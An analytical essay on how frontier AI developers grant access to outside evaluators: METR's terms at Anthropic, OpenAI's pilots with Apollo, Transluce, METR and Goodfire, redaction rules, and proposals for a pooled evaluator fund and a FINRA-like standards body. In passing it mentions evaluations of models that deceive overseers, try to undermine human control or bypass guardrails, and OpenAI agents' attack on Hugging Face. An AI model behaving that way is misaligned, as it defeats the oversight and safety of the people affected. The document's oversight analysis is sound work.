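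According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

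### METR's terms at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic chose METR, but neither CNA nor UA.News reports whether it also had to approve each of the six people.

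Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of the models) remain off limits. METR can probably judge most risks without reading Anthropic's legal advice. Excluding architecture could matter more, since a new design might, for example, make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. METR has also said its report will describe the scope and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

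Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, they have access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second.

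METR was the only evaluator in the third tier in October. Anthropic said its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, therefore had less access than the unpaid METR, at least at first.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In that tier, Anthropic has the formal power to refuse publication altogether, regardless of SecureBio's own publication rules. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after this review.

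In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it relies on evaluators instead of publishing everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The arrangement works only if the public trusts the evaluators' judgement on evidence it cannot see.

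### Conclusions without the evidence

On 5 November, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was a large part of the reason.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could also redact anything from this work that wasn't already public, whereas the embedded agreement lets it redact only narrow categories.

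Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

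In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. The argument is serious, but it applies most strongly to the evidence outsiders most need to check a claim about acceleration.

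The missing evidence matters because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to read it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that the science of loss of control is too young for the public to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

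METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

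### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has different terms.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, if it poses security risks or to protect intellectual property, and it selects the employees the evaluators may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

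Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from employees. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could report this if it found logs that confirmed it. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's attestation, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI when an employee is mistaken, but it also gives the company a say over testimony that might embarrass it.

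Transluce's pilot is shorter, running for six weeks from early December. Its staff will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays neither Transluce nor its staff, but covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

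Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. According to Mother Jones, Transluce can speak only with researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of OpenAI's governance.

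Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will test at least one such model. It could report a serious fault in that model to the board committee, which receives the unredacted findings, but not to the public. A developer's newest models are often internal at first, so this restriction could hide the findings that matter most for future risk.

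METR plans two assessments at OpenAI, one of misbehaviour during the company's largest training run of a particular kind and one of the systems that monitor its models. METR would set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing the internal workings of AI models, has a different role. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to find and fix problems, but the company will also publish some of what it learns.

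It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire. Neither Mother Jones nor NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* mentions a fee for either, though both articles examine the terms critically. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible sale can influence an evaluator as a fee does, though a company that has just refused a sale may be less open to such influence than most.

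| Assessment | Payment | Selection | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None | Anthropic chose METR | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three categories excluded; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI sets the scope and selects interviewees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions; limits on using interviews |
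| Transluce at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff | OpenAI decides on further requests and approves interviewees | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models; disputes can go to a board committee |
| METR at OpenAI | None | OpenAI chose METR | One training run, within agreed limits; METR sets priorities inside them | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
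| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI chose Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with few details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

In every row, the developer chose the evaluator and set the limits of its access. The unpaid evaluators differ widely in what they may see and publish, and METR has different terms at the two companies even though neither pays it.

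### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

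OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, and the assessors will see training data and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see. But it doesn't address the charge that Altman promised more. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He thinks the pilots may well satisfy the accord. He welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to start them, and hopes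 they will lead to the access Altman promised.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The news in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety made critics more suspicious of its plans. The company cites its rules on sensitive information, but two of the employees say they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face. All three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

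The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee who tells an evaluator something useful may also be disclosing something sensitive. The public has too little evidence to judge whether these employees broke a rule or whether OpenAI applied it fairly.

Apollo's terms could make OpenAI employees who aren't on the approved list even warier of talking to evaluators. If one of them contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't report a problem in confidence without the company knowing about the contact. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR, which should make such conversations easier, although an employee could still fear the consequences of an especially damaging disclosure.

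### Access that the developer can withdraw

In September 2026, before either company had published its terms, the writer SE Gyges raised a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that access is no check on a company that can revoke it at will.

The formula p × n × (F + A) shows why embedding could make this problem worse. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, so F is zero, but embedding increases A, the yearly value of access. In the earlier invented example, an evaluator with a $2 million fee and access worth $1 million expected to lose $3 million by publishing an adverse finding. If embedding made access worth $3 million, an unpaid evaluator would also expect to lose $3 million (0.25 × 4 × $3 million).

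METR's terms at Anthropic address part of Gyges's objection. Anthropic can't veto an adverse finding, and METR can tell the public if it disagrees with a redaction. But neither CNA nor UA.News reports any obligation on Anthropic to keep METR for a fixed period or to invite it back. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But the law gives regulators the right to inspect banks, and a bank can't remove the examiners after a bad report.

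Anthropic's record so far suggests that p, the chance of losing access after an adverse finding, is low for METR. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. After METR's criticism in November, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a public break with METR could have alarmed investors. These cases don't show how Anthropic would react if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep on the market.

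The pilots at OpenAI will end unless the company agrees to extend or repeat them. Transluce's six-week pilot runs until about mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment, with broader access, early that year, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company over access for the second.

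## A pooled developer fund that chooses and pays evaluators

With a pooled fund, developers would still pay for evaluations, but the fund would choose and hire the evaluators. An evaluator in Transluce's position would no longer have to seek its next assignment from the company it was assessing. Anthropic has said it would like funding to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Nobody has yet created such a fund for frontier AI, though several developers have paid into a smaller fund that supports safety research.

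### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

The idea of a shared body for evaluations goes back at least to 2023, when *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues) proposed an organisation that both developers and outside evaluators would join. The organisation would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them to accredited evaluators and develop standards.

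Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed only six publicly known evaluators of large-scale AI risks as of September 2023, though they noted that there might be others. These included Apollo Research, the RAND Corporation and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. They complained that evaluators working with the leading developers seemed to study only extreme risks and neglected wider harms to society.

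A central body could have spread the work more evenly. But developers would have been members of the body that arranged their evaluations, so its independence would have depended on how far its rules limited their influence.

### How the AI Assessment Fund would work

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press. Their model is the TÜV, a group of German inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and this grew into the first TÜV. The AI fund would work as follows:

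1. Each leading developer contributes a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. Philanthropic donors can add to this.
2. An independent non-profit administers the money, with input from industry and civil society.
3. The fund sets eligibility rules for evaluators, such as a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, and approves a set of evaluation methods that can change over time.
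4. The fund selects the evaluator for each developer and pays it.
5. After a set period the evaluator has to move on, much as companies listed in Britain have to change their auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund by bringing its founding members together and providing the initial money. They also want a protected channel where evaluators can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. It is hard to see what penalty a voluntary fund could impose, since expelling a company would only free it from paying.

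### What 0.05% would raise

The levy is a simple product:

contribution = rate × base

Koivula and Tlaie estimate that contributing 0.05% of capital spending would come to about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on the top companies' capital spending at the time, which ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. They note that the contribution would be similar to the average audit fee for an S&P 500 company.

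Capital spending has since grown very quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*).

| Base | Capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% |
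|---|---|---|
| Lowest company figure in the 2025 proposal | $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| Highest company figure in the 2025 proposal | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Amazon's plan for 2026 | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together, 2026 | $725 billion | $362.5 million |

The 2026 contributions are almost certainly overestimated. The proposal would levy only spending on developing general-purpose AI, while these totals cover everything the companies build, including data centres for cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. If a fifth of the $725 billion counted, a share made up here for illustration, the four companies would owe $72.5 million, or about $18 million each, which is within the original range. The fund would need to check the spending each company reports, since a company could lower its contribution by classifying a data centre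 as general cloud capacity.

Even $72.5 million is a lot of money for this field. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, the world's best-funded government tester of frontier models, has an annual budget of about £66 million, and its American counterpart gets $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. A fund that suddenly had that much each year might struggle to find enough qualified people to pay.

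Koivula and Tlaie like capital spending as a base because the fund would grow automatically with AI development. But a 77% rise in construction doesn't mean that evaluators have 77% more work. The fund could instead set its budget first and divide it by the base to get the rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a continuous audit of one developer would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, audits of five developers would cost $25 million. With a base of $145 billion, a fifth of $725 billion, the rate would be about 0.017%, a third of the proposed one.

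### Other bases for the levy

Basing contributions on capital spending can also charge the wrong company. If a cloud company builds a data centre and a developer rents it to train a model, the capital spending belongs to the cloud company. Revenue, training compute (the amount of computation used to train models) and the number of models released would each divide the cost differently.

The table splits a $60 million budget among three hypothetical developers. Developer A owns its data centres, B rents its computing power and has high sales, and C is a new company that has trained a large model but released nothing.

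| Base | A's share of the bill | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (A $90bn, B $9bn, C $1bn) | $54m | $5.4m | $0.6m |
| AI revenue (A $20bn, B $40bn, C nothing) | $20m | $40m | nothing |
| Training compute (A 40%, B 40%, C 20%) | $24m | $24m | $12m |
| Models released (A four, B two, C none) | $40m | $20m | nothing |

One advantage of charging developers based on revenue is that they already report it to auditors and tax authorities, though Google or Microsoft would have to separate AI revenue from the rest. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, called in 2026 for a levy on the revenue of all commercial AI providers in Europe, including foreign ones, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. That money would support European culture, but a fund for evaluations could collect money the same way. But developer C would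 pay nothing under a revenue levy, even though its untested model may be as dangerous as any other developer's.

Of the four, only training compute charges C a substantial amount. Regulators already consider compute when deciding which companies to cover. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American advocacy group, would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It warns that compute is an imperfect guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Companies also treat their compute figures as commercially sensitive.

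Spending on training would be a narrower base than capital spending, but the rate would have to be much higher. At 0.05%, a developer at ARI's threshold of $100 million would owe $50,000, far less than the low-end cost of a limited audit, $300,000. The fund would need a minimum contribution, or the largest developers would have to subsidise the others.

A fee per model comes closest to charging for the work involved. Kalkar and colleagues point out that American drug companies have paid such fees since 1992 to fund the government's review of their clinical trials. But AI companies release many small updates, and a flat fee would encourage them to bundle updates or keep more models for internal use. Kalkar and colleagues would vary the fee with the expected workload, based on material changes to a model, the access an evaluator needs and the complexity of the assessment. This is fairer, but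 someone has to estimate the workload before the evaluation starts.

### Assigning evaluators by draw

The AI Assessment Fund would choose the evaluators, but Koivula and Tlaie don't specify how. A random draw is one possibility. The example below is an illustration and not part of their proposal. It uses five developers, roughly the number of frontier labs counted by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026), and six evaluators, as many as were on the 2023 list. The administrator would:

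1. list the evaluators that meet the eligibility rules;
2. strike out, for each developer, any evaluator that has a conflict of interest or no free staff;
3. start with the developer that has the fewest evaluators left, draw one at random, and remove it from the other lists;
4. repeat the draw after two years, leaving out the evaluator that has just finished a term with that developer.

Suppose each evaluator can handle one developer at a time, and evaluator 6 is busy with government work for the first two years. Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 have conflicts of interest with developer A, perhaps because they sell it consulting or their staff hold its shares. Evaluator 1 also has a conflict with developer B.

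| Developer | Struck out for conflicts | Already assigned | Left in the draw | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | None | 4, 5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 2 |
| C | None | 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 |
| D | None | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| E | None | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |

Every developer gets an evaluator, but when the administrator reaches E, only one name is left, so there is no draw to make. The order also matters. If C and D had gone first and drawn evaluators 4 and 5, A would have had no evaluator.

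Rotation shortens A's list further. Evaluator 6 is free for the second term and has no conflicts, so A can draw from 5 and 6. If it draws 6 and evaluators can never return to the same developer, only 5 remains for the third term, and A runs out after six years. If evaluators can return after sitting out one term, 4 is also available for the third. A developer needs at least one more conflict-free evaluator than the number of terms each has to sit out, and those evaluators must be free when their turn comes.

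The shortage would be worse if developers needed separate specialists for each area of risk. ARI's blueprint has five areas, from biological and other weapons to loss of control. One assignment per area for each of five developers makes 25 assignments, more than four per evaluator in the example. The Institute for Security and Technology instead concludes from the small number of developers that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private field from scratch.

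Where there are enough evaluators, a draw takes away much of a developer's power to reward or punish them. The developer no longer controls the fee, so F drops out of the formula p × n × (F + A). Rotation reduces n, the number of years of work an evaluator can lose. With a fund, n might be two, and p, the chance that the developer responds to an adverse finding by withholding access for the rest of the term, might be 10%. If access were still worth $1 million a year, the expected loss from publishing the finding would be 0.1 × 2 × $1 million, or $200,000, compared with $3 million in the first example.

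However, the evaluator would depend on the administrator, which decides who is on the list. A draw also gives a barely qualified evaluator the same chance as the best one, and rotation replaces people just as they have come to know a company's systems.

Kalkar and colleagues would rely more on judgement. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would check their expertise, security and staffing before comparing prices. If several qualified, the committee would choose among them by rotation or competition. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. This should produce better matches than a draw, but it gives the committee more discretion and so gives lobbyists more opportunity to influence the choice.

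ARI would leave developers some choice. Once enough accredited evaluators exist, each developer would select one for each area of risk and the government would assign a second. If the evaluators that developers selected kept finding fewer problems than the assigned ones, the government would have evidence that developers were choosing lenient evaluators. But this would double the demand for evaluators.

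### The existing AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the closest existing example of developers pooling money for outside work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, launched it in late 2023 together with the philanthropic donors Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund at $12 million in total, rather than per year.

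The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in late 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second group came from over 100 proposals and included Apollo Research, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Faculty, which Accenture has since bought. That leaves at most about $2.8 million, before any running costs. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remainder will go to narrowly scoped research on urgent problems.

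The fund has mostly paid for developing ways to test models, not for independent tests of its contributors' new models. With its support, SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs or microscope images. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Developers' safety teams can use the virology test on their own models, but they decide when to run it and what to report.

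The terms also excluded tests before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states that the fund would support only research on deployed versions of models. No project title in the second round names a developer or a model, although several projects involve testing AI agents and may well have used contributors' models. The Forum's announcements describe no case in which the fund assigned an evaluator to one of its contributors.

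The fund's administration has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until announcing its own closure in June 2025. The Forum now manages the fund itself, and all six board members listed in the Forum's annual report were senior employees of member companies. This may do little harm when the fund pays for a virology test that any company can use, but it would matter much more if the same people oversaw the choice of who inspects their employers. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's role as a precedent for independent management, but that arrangement was already ending when their article appeared.

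### Companies that refuse to pay

A developer that stayed out of a voluntary fund would save its contribution and still benefit if the evaluations of its rivals made customers trust AI more. Suppose five developers split a $60 million budget equally, at $12 million each. If one leaves, the other four have to pay $15 million each, which gives them a reason to leave too. A fund that started with the Forum's members would also leave out some developers. The companies on the Forum's board were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so xAI and every Chinese developer were missing.

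Koivula and Tlaie answer that insurance and liability law could eventually make evaluation worth paying for. They say insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible evaluations, but concede that this is difficult when the risks are global. This is a better argument for having an evaluation than for paying into a fund, because a company could get the discount by hiring an approved evaluator itself.

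Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into the fund in advance, and the fund would hold a reserve. Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Those companies must pay fees to support it and face legal action if they don't. By contrast, clothing brands pay for factory safety programmes on a sliding scale under the International Accord, but it can charge only the brands that sign up.

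Developers can be required to pay for evaluations without pooling their money. In October 2026, details emerged of a draft federal bill from Anthropic under which independent evaluators would work under the Commerce Department. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reported that AI companies could pay the evaluators' salaries and called this a conflict of interest. How serious the conflict would be depends on whether each company pays its own evaluators or all the companies pay into a common fund that the department controls.

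### Contributors' influence and competition law

The companies that pay into a fund will want a say in how it spends their money. Koivula and Tlaie would have the administrator take input from industry, which is sensible because developers know their own systems best. Kalkar and colleagues would limit companies to giving technical advice on what an evaluation should cover, and would not let them vote on awards or help govern the administrator. Under their proposal, the fund could not tie an evaluator's pay to a favourable result or to the number of failures it finds. Separate officials would decide which evaluators are qualified, so the administrator couldn't drop a strict one from the list.

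Contributors with no vote can still influence a fund that depends on their continued payments. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep content on Meta's platforms. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and nobody can end a contract without the trustees' consent. But Meta decides whether to top up the trust, so the board depends on Meta in the long run.

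The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes funding from both the American environmental regulator and the motor industry. Independent committees oversee and review its research. Kalkar and colleagues draw on both examples. For AI, they also propose a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

Competition law is another difficulty, because the fund's contributors are rivals. If they meet to discuss evaluations, they may learn about one another's release plans, and if they agree on eligibility rules, they could shut out an evaluator they all dislike. Koivula and Tlaie say an independent non-profit administrator would help with such concerns. It could deal with each company separately and keep that company's plans from the others. But companies that set up a fund voluntarily would still have to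 agree on the rate and the first set of rules. A levy set by law should cause less trouble, since each company would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with its competitors.

### The missing right of access

A fund can assign an evaluator to a developer, but it can't make the developer give that evaluator access to its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as bringing in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the developer still controls both.

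Suppose the fund pays an evaluator for 20 days of testing, and the developer allows only five. The fund can complain publicly or withhold its approval, but the evaluator still has only five days. Koivula and Tlaie say evaluators must have sufficient access, and suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments to protect the company's secrets. These measures would address the concerns of a developer worried about leaks, but would not help with one that doesn't want the test.

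A voluntary fund could partly solve this by contract. Developers that joined could promise every assigned evaluator a minimum number of days, specified documents and interviews with staff. Breaking this promise would breach an agreement with the whole fund, which is more serious than declining one evaluator's request, but a developer could still leave the fund when the agreement ended. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration body whose decisions on access disputes would be final and legally binding. Such a body would need legislation.

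Koivula and Tlaie do not say who would control publication. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the evaluator would send its findings to both the company and the oversight body, and the company could not suppress or alter them. The public would receive a statement of assurance and anonymous, aggregated results. A regulator would learn more than it does now, but the public might learn less about a particular company than it does from METR's redacted reports on Anthropic.

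## An industry-funded standards body: the proposal by Demis Hassabis

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would eventually need the body's approval to release a frontier model in the United States, which would give it the power over access that a fund lacks. Most of its money would come from the companies whose models it tested.

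### What the body would do

Hassabis's proposed Standards Body would work under federal oversight. It would test what models can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and check them for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests related to national security.

Only "frontier-class" models would need testing. A model would qualify by scoring above certain thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer let others download it. The body would update the thresholds as models improved, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might need testing one year but not the next, though it would be just as dangerous.

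At first, developers would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the full period would just meet the 20 business days that an evaluation often needs, according to the AEF-1 standard. But "up to" sets a maximum, so a developer could offer only four days, as SecureBio got with Astra. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger commitment. The review would apparently not cover models that a developer used only internally.

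Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis sets no date for this and doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that the proposal lacked a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to compulsory testing. Under Hassabis's proposal, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

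In his essay, Hassabis proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority and some seats for industry and government. In the essay, he writes that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that the body could hire excellent staff and pay for computing power. He gives neither an amount nor a formula for dividing the cost.

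### More power than a fund

The AI Assessment Fund would hire evaluators and approve their methods. Hassabis's body would also write the tests, run or commission them, and eventually decide whether a model had passed.

| Question | AI Assessment Fund | Hassabis's body at first | Hassabis's body once testing is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developers, by a levy on capital spending, and donors | Mostly developers | Mostly developers |
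| Who tests? | An evaluator that the fund selects | The body, with federal agencies and possibly outside auditors | The same |
| Who writes the tests? | Evaluators, using methods the fund approves | The body, in consultation with developers | The body, eventually with secret tests of its own |
| Who grants access? | The developer | The developer | The developer, but it can't release the model in the US without passing |
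| Who controls publication? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

This would largely solve the access problem for models on their way to market. It would also make any leniency more harmful, because a low pass mark at the standards body would benefit every developer at once, whereas a lenient evaluator assigned by a fund benefits one developer until the next evaluator takes over.

Developers could influence that mark early on. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a Tech Trenches newsletter essay opposing the plan, objects that developers would help design the first tests, while the body would build independent, secret ones only "eventually".

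The same essay argues that the plan would favour large companies, because a review costs a small developer more relative to its size. Hassabis's plan would exempt models below the frontier, but a start-up would lose that exemption once it built a frontier model.

### FINRA and its critics

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerages and licenses people in the securities business (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Member firms fund it through fees, and brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join. Tech Trenches gives its 2024 operating revenue as $1.62 billion, including $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from members, with a further $66 million from fines. Public members outnumber industry members on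 its board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

Critics say FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at FINRA's power to label risky brokerages as "restricted". FINRA didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year, while SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't neutral, but if it was right about even a few of those firms, FINRA missed them.

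Andrew Tuch, a law professor, read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. According to Tech Trenches, he found that FINRA had sanctioned 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch considered self-regulation of investment bankers a failure, though his findings don't prove that FINRA was lenient, since the SEC can also bring cases.

An AI body could face more pressure from the firms that fund it than FINRA does, since FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms and can survive angering any one of them. If five frontier developers paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the AI body's industry funding.

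### Influence, drifting boards and secret findings

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer but worry about how it would work in practice. Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the federal standards institute on AI.

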